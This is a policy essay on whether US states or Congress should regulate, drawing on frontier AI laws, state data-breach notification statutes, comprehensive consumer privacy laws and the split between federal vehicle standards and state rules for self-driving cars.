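Critics also object that the California effect lets one strict state govern everyone. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. That is plausible for Illinois's audits, because an auditor examines a company's safety procedures as a whole and can't sensibly limit the audit to Illinois customers. Illinois's legislature may therefore have created a national duty. OpenAI can accept this because it wants Congress to take over. EPIC's floor would let states keep setting national rules permanently, so developers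 could never be sure the rules were settled.

But states have also moved towards leniency. New York cut its bill back to match California's. EPIC says Colorado's replacement law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The GW Regulatory Studies Center attributes the narrowing or rollback of legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas to President Trump's December 2025 order. A strict state's law can set the rules for other states only if it survives this pressure.

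That supports the opposite objection, that states are agreeing on rules too weak to matter. CSIS, which favours the state approach, concedes that the most widely accepted measures are a "minimum common denominator". Many of them are what the leading companies already say they do. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

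The missing rule is a duty to hold back a dangerous model. An early version of New York's bill included this duty, but legislators removed it. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced it to do so. Laws that require published safety plans give states something to enforce, but they mostly let developers decide how much risk is too much.

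### What happens once Congress acts

The two camps disagree most about timing. If Congress had copied California's law in early 2026 and barred states from going further, Illinois could not have added audits that summer. OpenAI now lists audits among the essential elements of a national standard. If state experiments are useful, ending them as soon as three states agree could prevent the next improvement.

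OpenAI can reply that Congress is free to go beyond the state laws, and that federal testers have access to classified information that no state can match. Those are good reasons for a strong federal role in testing models, but weaker reasons to stop a state from requiring an extra audit. A federal law that bars states from adding requirements also depends on Congress to keep it up to date, and both camps turned to the states because Congress was slow.

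Developers are divided. Anthropic wants courts to read preemption narrowly and resolve any ambiguity in favour of state authority, according to Jung. OpenAI's blueprint also asks Congress for limited preemption, covering only state laws on frontier risks. It doesn't extend to laws on hiring or lending algorithms, on which EPIC and many of OpenAI's fellow technology companies still strongly disagree.

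## Data breach notification: do fifty state laws converge without Congress?

Every state now has a breach notification law, and Congress has never passed a general law to replace them. Breach notification is therefore the longest-running test of whether states arrive at the same rules without federal legislation. The states agree on the basic duty, and most of their amendments move in the same direction, but a company with customers across the country still can't lawfully send all of them the same letter.

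### From one statute to fifty

In April 2002 a hacker broke into the computers that ran California's state payroll, which held the names, salaries and Social Security numbers of more than 260,000 employees. The employees did not find out for two months, according to InformationWeek. That September the governor signed the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), which from 1 July 2003 required state agencies and businesses to tell Californians when an intruder had obtained their unencrypted personal data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, noted in *California Security Breach Notification Law Goes into Effect July 1, 2003* (2003) that companies had to comply wherever they were located. The law therefore required a firm in Georgia to notify its Californian customers of a breach, but not its Georgian ones.

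Criminals posing as small businesses opened accounts with ChoicePoint, a Georgia data broker, and bought personal records on what the company first put at about 145,000 people. In February 2005 ChoicePoint wrote to roughly 35,000 Californians, the only people it had a legal duty to tell. Attorneys general in other states demanded the same for their residents, and the company then notified people in the rest of the country. Legislators elsewhere now had a simple argument for copying California's law, since their constituents had nearly missed the warning because of where they lived.

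States copied SB 1386 quickly at first and then very slowly. Hamilton (2025), in a law journal article on the spread of these statutes, counts only seven states that passed their first law after 2008, so more than forty acted within about six years of SB 1386. The last two were South Dakota, whose governor signed its law on 21 March 2018, and Alabama, whose governor signed a week later. That completed what the law firm King & Spalding (2018) called a "nationwide patchwork quilt".

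Late adopters did more than copy California's text. Alabama's statute apparently drew on many other states' laws and added fairly detailed duties to keep data secure, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Alabama Becomes the Final State to Enact a Data Breach Notification Law* (2018). But late adopters have not always kept up. According to Hamilton, eight of the states that legislated by 2008 later amended their laws to cover biometric data, such as fingerprints, and none of the seven latecomers had done so.

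### How a breach law works

Breach laws cover only certain kinds of data, commonly a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number with the code needed to use it. Legislators chose these because criminals use them for identity theft. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, thinks Hawaii's law may be the narrowest, because it covers roughly these data and no more. California's law is much broader. Its current text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), also covers medical and health insurance information, biometric and genetic data, passport numbers, records from number-plate readers, and a username with its password.

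Most states fall between Hawaii and California. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) surveys the fifty states and the District of Columbia as of 1 January 2026. Of these 51 jurisdictions, 24 explicitly cover medical information, 22 cover biometric data and only 9 cover paper records. Smaller differences in wording can also affect whether notice is required. *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026) notes that a stolen Social Security number without a name may not require notice in Minnesota, while a stolen account number alone can be enough in Wisconsin.

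States also disagree about whether a company may stay silent when it thinks a breach is harmless. California requires notice once the company reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired the data. Wyoming requires it only if an investigation finds that someone has misused the data or is reasonably likely to. If a clerk emailed a customer file to the wrong firm, which promptly deleted it and confirmed this in writing, the company would probably have to notify its Californian customers but not those in Wyoming. This is the most important difference among the state laws because it determines whether people hear about a breach at all.

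The states nearly agree on encryption. California requires no notice if a thief takes encrypted data without the key. South Dakota's definition of a breach works the same way. Wyoming's law has no explicit exemption, but Privacy Rights Clearinghouse concludes that properly encrypted data would not meet the law's test of likely misuse, so a company would not have to give notice there either.

Most states set no fixed deadline for notifying consumers and usually require notice "without unreasonable delay". Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 20 states with a fixed deadline: five allow 30 days, ten allow 45 and five allow 60. The count omits Maine, which has had a 30-day rule since 2019 according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a study of breach reports by actuarial researchers. The true number is therefore at least 21.

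In 36 of the 51 jurisdictions, a company must also notify a state agency, usually the attorney general. Avanzi and colleagues reported that 54 jurisdictions, including three territories, had breach laws in 2021. Of these, 14 required companies to report every breach that triggered the law, and another 19 required a report only when a breach affected more than 250, 500 or 1,000 residents, depending on the state.

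The states split almost evenly on whether people can sue under the breach law itself, with 24 of the 51 jurisdictions allowing it. In the others, people must rely on state officials or find some other legal ground. Only six jurisdictions require a company to pay for credit monitoring or similar protection after a breach.

Dempsey calls the overall result "a nationwide rule — but with variations". This fairly describes the duty to notify, but it understates how much the variations can matter to people whose data has been stolen.

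### One breach in three states

Suppose a staffing agency in Ohio discovers on 1 June 2026 that hackers have copied a file containing the names and unencrypted Social Security numbers of workers, including 2,000 in California, 300 in Massachusetts and 40 in Wyoming. All three states require the agency to notify their affected residents, since criminals who steal Social Security numbers are likely to use them.

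| | California | Massachusetts | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for letters to residents | 1 July, unless police ask for a delay or the agency needs longer to establish the scope of the breach | As soon as practicable, even if the agency is still counting victims | As soon as possible, with no fixed date |
| Does the letter describe the breach? | Yes, in general terms | No, the law forbids it | Yes, in general terms |
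| Free identity-theft services | At least 12 months | At least 18 months | None required |
| Report to the state | A sample letter to the attorney general within 15 days of notifying residents | A report to the attorney general and the consumer affairs office | None required |
| Can residents sue under the breach law? | Yes | Yes | No |

The agency can meet the deadlines by following the strictest rule everywhere. If it sends every letter within a couple of weeks, it should satisfy all three states. It can also offer everyone 18 months of free protection, which is more than California or Wyoming requires.

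State rules on the contents of the letter are harder to reconcile. California requires the title "Notice of Data Breach" and set headings, including "What Happened?". In Massachusetts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the law, the letter must not state the nature of the breach or the number of residents affected, but must explain such things as how to freeze a credit file and the right to obtain a police report. The state's guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Data Breach Notifications*, says that both omitted details must be included in the reports to the attorney general and the consumer affairs office.

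No single letter can therefore be lawful in both California and Massachusetts, so the agency needs two versions. One goes to Massachusetts, and the other can serve both California and Wyoming if the agency adds a few things Wyoming requires, such as a toll-free number, a description of what the company has done to secure its system, and advice to check accounts and credit reports.

The state laws do conflict here, but this is easy to handle. The agency already has the workers' addresses, so it can sort them by state before printing the notices. The legal work of finding out which rules apply is a bigger burden, and it grows with the number of states. The company also has to do this work in the weeks after an attack, when it is busy repairing its systems.

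Which states require notice depends on what is stolen and in what form. If burglars took the same records on paper, only Massachusetts would require letters, because the California and Wyoming laws cover only computerised data. If the stolen file held names and medical diagnoses but no Social Security or account numbers, the agency would have to notify people in California and Wyoming but not in Massachusetts.

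### Why Congress never replaced the state laws

Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced a federal notification bill in June 2003, before her own state's law took effect, and InformationWeek was already describing a similar federal law as "on the way". Two later bills got further. The House passed the Data Accountability and Trust Act in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. In April 2015, after large data thefts from retailers such as Target and Home Depot, a House committee approved the Data Security and Breach Notification Act by 29 votes to 20, but the bill did not reach the House floor.

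Both bills would have displaced state breach laws. Companies wanted a federal law mainly to replace the state rules, since a federal floor would have added another set of rules to follow. Officials in states with strict laws had the opposite interest. In July 2015, 47 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders asking them not to preempt state law.

The disagreement over harmless breaches made a compromise harder. Under the 2009 bill, a company would not have had to notify anyone if it found no reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other unlawful conduct. The 2015 bill focused on financial harm. Supporters of such thresholds argue that people who receive too many warnings will ignore them. Opponents object that the company that lost the data decides how dangerous the loss is. A federal threshold would have changed little in Wyoming, but Californians would have received fewer notices.

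Enforcement was a third obstacle. The 2009 and 2015 bills relied on the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general, and gave individuals no right to sue. People in many states would have lost a right their legislature had given them. A bill that kept private lawsuits or the strictest triggers would have appealed much less to business.

Pressure for a federal law then faded, probably because the states had dealt with the most obvious problem. After ChoicePoint, supporters could point to millions of Americans with no right to a warning, but by 2018 every state required one. The remaining complaint was about compliance costs, and by then law firms were publishing charts of every state's requirements and companies were used to working with them. The Minnesota legal guide still calls the variety among state laws one of the most compelling reasons for a federal statute, but inconvenience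 to lawyers sways fewer votes in Congress than constituents who were never told about a breach.

Federal rules for particular industries also removed some of the pressure for one general statute, because those industries had less to gain from it. Banks and health care providers already have federal notification duties. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 42 of the 51 jurisdictions exempt financial institutions that comply with the federal financial privacy law, and 33 exempt organisations covered by the federal health privacy law.

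Federal involvement did not produce a uniform rule. Perkins Coie's *2025 Breach Notification Law Update* (2025) calls federal agencies' requirements "wide-ranging and analytically different". Securities firms must notify customers under one set of rules. Under a separate 2022 statute, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report major incidents to a federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, though the agency had delayed its final rule until 2026. If Congress legislates one industry at a time, companies can still have several overlapping duties.

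### Shorter deadlines and weaker penalties

Since 2024, the two largest states with vague deadlines have replaced them with 30-day limits. New York adopted its limit in December 2024, and California followed in October 2025, effective January 2026. California's amendment passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB446* (2025).

Evidence suggested that the old wording had failed. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse examined California notifications from 2020 to 2025 that gave the dates of both the breach and the notice, and found that only about 10 percent would have met a 30-day deadline. That figure somewhat understates compliance, because the new deadline runs from the discovery of a breach, which sometimes comes months later. Avanzi and colleagues also found that reporting delays were growing across the eight states they studied.

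The two 30-day rules differ. New York removed a provision that let companies delay notice while they worked out the scope of a breach, but California kept its own. A company still investigating on day 30 must notify New Yorkers but may be able to delay notifying Californians. California also softened its bill before passing it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025) describes a version that required companies to report to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering a breach. Industry objected that companies often don't know by then whether 500 people are affected, and in the final law the 15 days start when the company notifies consumers.

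Other states are adopting changes made earlier elsewhere. Pennsylvania began requiring notice to its regulator and free credit monitoring in 2024, according to Inside Privacy's *Oklahoma Substantially Amends Its Data Breach Notification Statute* (2025). Oklahoma's first revision of its law since 2008 took effect in January 2026. It extends the law to biometric data and requires a report to the attorney general when a breach affects 500 or more residents. Perkins Coie describes the changes as in line with those other states made over the previous few years.

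Progress is uneven, though. Workplace Privacy Report's *Proposed State Laws for Breach Notification Could Reshape Incident Response Plans* (2026) lists bills that failed this year in Connecticut, Hawaii and Oklahoma. Two others were still pending in May. New York's would require at least 12 months of free identity-theft services, as California already does. New Jersey's would end substitute notice, such as a website posting, which many companies use when writing to everyone would cost too much. That would move New Jersey away from the other states.

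Lawyers who track these statutes disagree about the trend. Foley (2025) describes "increasingly frequent and divergent changes", while Perkins Coie found that breach laws changed relatively little in 2025 and that several of the changes followed familiar patterns. On what companies must tell people, Perkins Coie seems closer to right. States are covering more data and setting firmer deadlines, and few are moving the other way. But the gap between the strictest and loosest laws can still widen, because California keeps amending its law while some other states leave theirs unchanged.

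Foley's description better fits the legal consequences of a breach. Nebraska now bars class actions over cybersecurity incidents unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Texas protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages if they follow a recognised security standard. Oklahoma lets a company defend itself against civil penalties by showing that it had reasonable safeguards. California, by contrast, still lets its residents sue. States with nearly identical notice requirements can therefore impose very different consequences for failing to notify.

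### What the breach laws suggest about AI

The strongest argument for state lawmaking is that every state, including conservative ones such as Alabama and South Dakota, passed a breach notification law without Congress. States also kept improving the rules. SB 1386 originally covered little more than Social Security, driving licence and financial account numbers, and it had no fixed deadline. If Congress had made it a federal ceiling in 2005, states could not have added biometric data, reports to the attorney general or the 30-day limit, and supporters would have had to get each change through Congress.

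Supporters of a single federal rulebook can reply that the states took more than fifteen years and still did not produce one rule. Alabamians waited that long for a right that Californians had in 2003. Such a delay would be much harder to accept for a dangerous AI system than for a stolen card number. The conflict between California's and Massachusetts's requirements for notification letters also shows that states can copy a template and still contradict each other. That conflict did little damage because companies can easily send a different letter in each state, but varying an AI model by state is harder.

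Breach notification is a poor precedent for OpenAI's plan to have states copy one another until Congress adopts their common rules. All fifty states passed breach laws, and Congress still did not act. The states' success seems to have weakened the case for federal legislation, so a company that supports state AI laws in the hope of a federal one may end up with only the state laws. That would suit EPIC better than OpenAI, since stricter states could still go further.

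The case for convergence would be weaker if, several years from now, the thirty or so jurisdictions without a fixed deadline still had none, or if more states added requirements that no other state shares, as New Jersey's bill does. The claim that companies can manage the differences would be doubtful if investigators found that conflicting state rules had regularly delayed warnings to victims. If Congress passed a general breach law now, with every state already covered, that would show that state success does not remove the pressure for federal action.

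## Consumer privacy: what happens when states copy a template and keep diverging?

Comprehensive consumer privacy laws govern how companies in almost every industry handle personal data from day to day, whereas breach laws apply only after someone has obtained the data. Twenty-three states had passed a comprehensive law by November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*), but Congress has not. All of these states except California started from the same template, and many have since amended their laws.

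Only 19 of the 23 laws are in force. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's start on 1 January 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Counts differ because lawyers disagree about whether to include Florida, whose law mostly applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that also depend on online advertising, sell smart speakers or run a large app store. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, counts 24 states, probably because it includes Florida. At a House hearing in June 2026, two witnesses each counted 22 states, but one included Florida and left out Louisiana, while the other did the reverse.

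### California's law and its rival

California passed the first of these laws, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in 2018. Campaigners had proposed a ballot initiative on privacy, but they withdrew it when the legislature rushed through a very similar bill. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, a study for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the act gave people no right to correct wrong data and no extra protection for sensitive data. In 2020 Californians approved a second ballot measure, which filled both gaps and created a state agency, now called CalPrivacy, to write rules and enforce the law.

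The rival text was the Washington Privacy Act, which Washington State legislators introduced in 2019 and brought back for several years. It never passed, largely because they could not agree on whether people should be able to sue companies. Virginia enacted a version in 2021, and Colorado followed the same year. *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025* (Fazlioglu, 2025) counts two more states that passed laws in 2022, seven in 2023 and seven in 2024. No state passed one in 2025, and four did in 2026.

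The two models differ on who must comply, what people can refuse and who can punish a company.

| | California | The Washington and Virginia template |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above a revenue threshold, and smaller ones that handle or sell enough people's data | Typically, businesses with data on 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if they earn a set share of revenue from selling data |
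| Whose data | Consumers, employees and business contacts | Consumers only |
| Rights over data | See, correct, delete and transfer it | The same, and usually a right to appeal if the company refuses |
| Opt-outs | Sale, targeted advertising and, under rules made in 2025, automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans | Sale, targeted advertising and profiling used for such decisions |
| Sensitive data | The company may use it until the person tells it to limit the use | The company must get consent first |
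| Right to cure (time to fix a violation and avoid a penalty) | None guaranteed since 2023 | 30 days in Virginia, with no end date |
| Enforcement | The attorney general and CalPrivacy; people can sue only over data breaches | The attorney general only |

California's law is stricter than Virginia's on some points but not all. Suppose a fitness app wants to use people's heart diagnoses to choose which ads they see. Virginia requires the app to ask first, while California lets it start without asking but requires it to stop if the user objects. California goes further by covering employees and having an agency that can keep adding rules.

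*Back to the Future, Part II*, by the data team at the law firm Constangy, says that other states chose the template because they found California's law too close to Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, and so too burdensome. That can't be the whole explanation, because the template also borrows much of its vocabulary from the European law, including the division between "controllers", which decide how to use data, and "processors", which handle it for them. Francis suggests that other legislatures had no stable text to copy from California because its law kept changing through ballot measures, amendments and new regulations.

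Francis also mentions coordinated lobbying for the template, and there is testimony to support this. In 2024 Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky who had introduced a stronger bill, told Vermont legislators that the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, informed by companies such as AT&T and Amazon, had demanded that it not advance. Kentucky then enacted a version of the template. *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (2026), given for the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, points out that ten Democratic and eleven Republican governors have signed laws with this structure. That shows the template can pass under governors of either party, but it is weaker evidence that legislators thought it the best available protection, since in Kentucky at least they had a stronger bill to consider.

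### How the copies drifted

Colorado's 2021 law already departed from Virginia's. Virginia counts a transfer of data as a sale only if the buyer pays money, while Colorado, like California, also counts transfers made for "other valuable consideration". A shop that gives an advertising company its customer list in return for free market research has sold the data in Colorado but not in Virginia, so only its Colorado customers can opt out. Twelve states, but not Virginia, now require companies to honour a browser setting that opts a person out on every site at once.

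Maryland made the biggest break from the template in 2024. Under most versions, a company may collect whatever data it reasonably needs for the purposes in its privacy policy. Connecticut's attorney general called this an "exploitable standard", because a company can justify almost any collection by listing another purpose. Maryland limits collection to what a company reasonably needs to provide the product the customer asked for. A recipe app could comply with the usual rule by disclosing that it collects users' locations for advertisers, but in Maryland it would struggle to show that it needs locations to provide recipes.

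Maryland is stricter still on sensitive data, which companies may collect only when strictly necessary and may not sell even if the person agrees. Bridegan (2026), who used to enforce privacy law for the Texas attorney general, told the House hearing that such bans go beyond any other comprehensive privacy law. Fitzgerald explained at the same hearing that the wording of the collection limit came from a federal bill that had failed two years earlier.

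Other states have moved partway towards Maryland. Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026) reports that Virginia, the source of the template, moved this spring to ban the sale of precise location data. Delaware has tightened its limits on collecting sensitive data, effective January 2027, and will apply its law to companies with data on 10,000 residents, down from 35,000. It will also require companies to investigate the third parties that receive their data. *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this duty as unique to Delaware.

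Alabama went the opposite way with its 2026 law, which exempts businesses with fewer than 500 employees that don't sell personal data and excludes many transfers for analytics and marketing from the definition of a sale. Companies always get 45 days to fix a violation, the longest such period in any state. Unlike 19 of the 22 laws on Fitzgerald's list, Alabama's doesn't require companies to assess risky uses of data in advance. Vermont's law, passed in the same season, covers companies with sensitive data on as few as 3,000 people and forbids them to track people's phones around health clinics.

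ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) concludes from cases like these that Republican and Democratic states are separating. The pattern exists, but it is less consistent than the law firm suggests. Louisiana, a Republican state, adopted a revenue threshold like California's and a broad definition of a sale, and its period for fixing violations ends after seven months. Kentucky extended its definition of sensitive data to cover technology that recognises what people watch on their televisions.

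Some amendments make these laws more alike. Utah gave people the right to correct their data in 2025, which left Iowa as the only state with such a law that lacks this right. But Goodloe counts at least 29 amendments so far and says the variation is growing. Some differences are also hard to see in a comparison chart. JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* (2026) warns that in one state the right to see one's data may cover only what the person provided, while in another it may cover much more.

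Amendments to the breach laws mostly gave people more warning, sooner. States are amending their shared privacy template to strengthen some protections and weaken others, so copying alone doesn't make their laws more alike over time.

### Three federal bills

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest to replacing the state laws. In July 2022 a House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have limited what companies could collect, displaced most state privacy laws and let individuals sue for actual damages or a court order. It never got a House floor vote. The Dispatch's *The States' Approach to Artificial Intelligence, Explained* reports that negotiators cut it from that year's big spending bill largely because California's lawmakers wanted an exemption for their own state's law. That law was then the only comprehensive state privacy law in force.

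The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 kept the compromise on lawsuits but made less progress. Five state laws were in force when its sponsors released a draft that April. According to EWSolutions (2026), a data consultancy, the official record shows no action after the bill was referred to committee.

Both bills ran into disputes over whether to displace state laws and whether individuals could sue, which Legis1 identifies as the recurring obstacles of the past decade. These disputes are hard to settle because each side opposes what the other demands. Companies want a federal law chiefly to get rid of state laws such as Illinois's biometric privacy act, under which people can sue. Consumer groups want stronger federal rules in exchange, and they want individuals to be able to sue to enforce them.

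Republicans stopped looking for that bargain in 2026. A working group of House Republicans spent 15 months on the SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce introduced on 22 April. According to LaCasse's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*, the bill had no Democratic partner and no Senate version, and its drafters took most of the language from Kentucky's law. The bill gives individuals no right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would have to give a company 45 days to fix any violation before acting.

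The SECURE Data Act has the widest preemption clause of the three bills. It would displace any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", wording similar to the phrase that defeated state rules on airline advertising. The 2022 bill used the narrower "covered by". In the *SECURE Data Act Letter* (2026), state officials warned congressional leaders that the clause could reach state breach notification laws and laws that hide the home addresses of judges and police officers. The dispute had expanded from twenty-odd privacy statutes to hundreds of other state laws.

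The bill's supporters had one strong argument. Goodloe counted 28 states without a comprehensive privacy law, and the bill would give their residents rights to see, correct and delete their data. It would also require consent for sensitive data, which California does not. This would be a clear gain for someone in Ohio, but someone in Maryland would lose the state's limit on data collection and its ban on selling sensitive data. A federal minimum that let states go further would have helped Ohio residents without weakening Maryland's protections, but it would not have given companies the single set of rules they wanted.

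The hearing on 3 June split along party lines, according to StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026). CalPrivacy and a coalition of 18 state attorneys general opposed the bill. On 3 November, Democrats won the Senate and were on course to take the House. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that this closes the Republican route to preemption for at least two years. Democrats can't pass a privacy law of their own either, because the president keeps his veto and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said in June that he still hoped for a compromise along the lines of the 2022 and 2024 bills. Such a compromise would have to get past the California members who resisted the 2022 bill.

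The privacy campaign, OpenAI's model for "reverse federalism", presented the state laws to Congress as a consensus but stalled before Congress adopted a common rule. The time it took to win over the states made adoption harder. The 2022 bill threatened one law in force, but by 2026 a federal bill would have threatened more than twenty enacted laws, and regulators in many states had cases to bring and powers to lose. A company that wants Congress to adopt a common state rule seems to have a better chance while only a few states have passed it.

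### What the cost estimates measure

The best-known estimate of the patchwork's cost comes from *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. It projected that fifty state laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion of that falling on small firms. Ten days after the study came out, a Senate Republican Policy Committee paper (2022) repeated the numbers. The $100 billion a year that Kristian Stout cites against state AI laws appears to be the same projection.

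The estimate assumes that all fifty states pass a law, but 23 have done so after eight years. More importantly, it doesn't isolate the cost of differences between state laws. It adds up the direct and indirect costs to businesses of privacy laws in states other than their own. Businesses would also face costs under fifty identical laws or a single federal law. To find the cost of divergence, one would have to subtract what the same businesses would pay under one national law of similar strength.

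MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche* reports that ITIF's model put the cost of California's law at $78 billion a year, of which $32 billion fell on businesses outside the state. That $32 billion is around 30 percent of the out-of-state total for all fifty states. It comes from one demanding law in a very large state, and businesses would pay it even if no other state had legislated. Costs should also fall as the template spreads, because a company that has built a tool to handle deletion requests from Virginians can use it for Indianans. ITIF's funders include Apple, Microsoft, Google and Intel, which is a reason to check its assumptions, and the main ones raise the total.

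California's own estimate is older and measures something different, the initial cost of complying with the state's 2018 act. Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consultancy, prepared it for the state's attorney general in August 2019 and put the cost at about $55 billion, or 1.8 percent of the state's economic output. The consultants assumed a cost per firm based on size, from $50,000 for firms with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for those with more than 500, and multiplied it by the number of firms the law might cover. That number included up to three-quarters of firms with revenue under $25 million.

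That share looks too high. A small firm fell under the act mainly if it handled data on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, or earned most of its revenue from selling data, and most restaurants and repair shops do neither. The 2020 ballot measure raised the threshold to 100,000. The assessment was also a forecast, made before the law took effect.

MediaPost sets California's $55 billion estimate beside ITIF's $46 billion estimate for businesses inside the state, and Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023) cites both studies in one footnote. The similarity between the numbers is misleading because California estimated a one-time cost of preparing to comply, while ITIF estimated an annual cost. Neither figure measures how much would be saved if Congress replaced differing state laws with one. California's could not, because it covered a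 single law at a time when no other state had one.

Evidence about small firms is thin too. Ashli Watts, head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the June hearing that about two-thirds of small businesses worry about complying with different state privacy laws. That figure doesn't measure costs, and many of these firms may be exempt. Minnesota, Nebraska and Texas explicitly exempt small businesses, according to ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026), and most other states exempt them through thresholds. The small firms with a real grievance are those that handle a lot of data, such as a start-up with a popular free app.

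### Fifty regimes, or a few

Goodloe told Congress that companies should not have to track "50 moving goalposts", but she also called the state laws "remarkably consistent". Comparisons of the laws support the second claim. ITIF found that 19 of the 21 laws it examined use the same basic definition of personal data. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove writes that the laws have more similarities than differences.

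Keir Lamont, head of US policy at the Future of Privacy Forum, which advises companies on these laws, told Axios in 2024 that there was "much more alignment between these laws than many folks had expected". He said most companies could build one compliance operation that handled the variations. This is good evidence against the fear of fifty separate regimes, because Lamont sees how companies comply in practice. But he spoke before most of the recent amendments, and warned even then that Maryland's law could lead to much bigger differences. In December 2025 Francis, writing for the same organisation, described the shared framework as "increasingly fragmented", though still partly compatible from state to state.

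Most of the differences are of degree, so a company can deal with them by following the strictest rule everywhere. It can ask every American for consent before using sensitive data and honour the browser opt-out in all fifty states. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Tech Brew's *Will US AI regulation follow the same path as data privacy?* that companies are generally safe if they follow the strongest law. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker & McKenzie, said in effect that this is getting harder, because an app that applied every state's strictest requirement to everyone would annoy users and lose some of them.

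Maryland's rules make it expensive for companies to follow a single national standard. The state bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent, so a data broker has to give up that revenue everywhere or treat Marylanders differently. The second option is cheaper, since the broker usually knows where people live. Tam says that businesses are making more of these choices about what to offer in each state. That keeps the patchwork workable for companies, but it also means that a strict state mainly protects its own residents.

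Companies that sell hiring or lending software will face the same choice, because the state bills on automated decisions borrow their central phrase, decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", from the privacy template. Separately, state regulators have started working together to enforce the privacy laws. Vermont's attorney general became the twelfth member of their bipartisan group this year, according to Law360's *State Privacy Enforcer Consortium Adds Vermont To Ranks*.

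For now, a national company faces roughly three sets of rules: California's, the common template, and the limits on collection and sale that Maryland introduced. The industry's fear of a patchwork will look more justified if the states that follow Maryland each write their own version of those limits, as Delaware has begun to do. If they copy Maryland's wording instead, companies may find it simpler to collect less data from everyone.

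## Autonomous vehicles: can regulation be split between design and use?

Congress has never settled who should regulate consumer privacy, but in 1966 it largely settled who should regulate cars. The federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states regulate how people drive them. The White House's proposal for AI would similarly stop states from regulating how developers build models but leave them some power over how people use them. Self-driving cars are a good test of this division because the software is both part of the vehicle and its driver.

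### The car and the driver

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes these standards, including those for brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards and don't need NHTSA's approval before selling them. NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect, even one that no standard covers.

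When a federal standard is in effect, the act allows a state to have its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. This restriction does not apply where NHTSA has no standard. The act also preserves ordinary lawsuits over crashes, within the limit set by *Geier*, the airbag case.

States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws, set insurance requirements and decide who pays after a crash. Seat belt rules combine federal and state law. A federal standard requires manufacturers to install the belts, and state law determines whether people must wear them, which New Hampshire doesn't require of adults.

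A state licenses people it judges able to drive safely. When software does the driving, that judgement is about equipment, which is NHTSA's responsibility. If a human driver carelessly fails to brake for a child who runs into the road, the state can prosecute the driver. If software fails to brake, the failure may be a defect in the car. The federal brake standard would not detect this, because it measures how quickly a car stops once something applies the brakes. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) quotes NHTSA as calling the decision to brake "an independent question" about the driving system's performance.

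State law had a gap too. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket, because the car had no human driver. Since July 2026 California has let police send a notice of the violation to the manufacturer instead.

### Nevada, California, Arizona and Texas

Nevada passed the first autonomous vehicle law in 2011, after lobbying by Google. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence", sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself. The legislature told the state's motor vehicle department to create a special endorsement for driving licences, in keeping with the states' traditional role of regulating drivers. It also told the department to set minimum safety standards for the vehicles, which had traditionally been a federal role. NHTSA had no standard for driving software, so the 1966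 act's ban did not apply.

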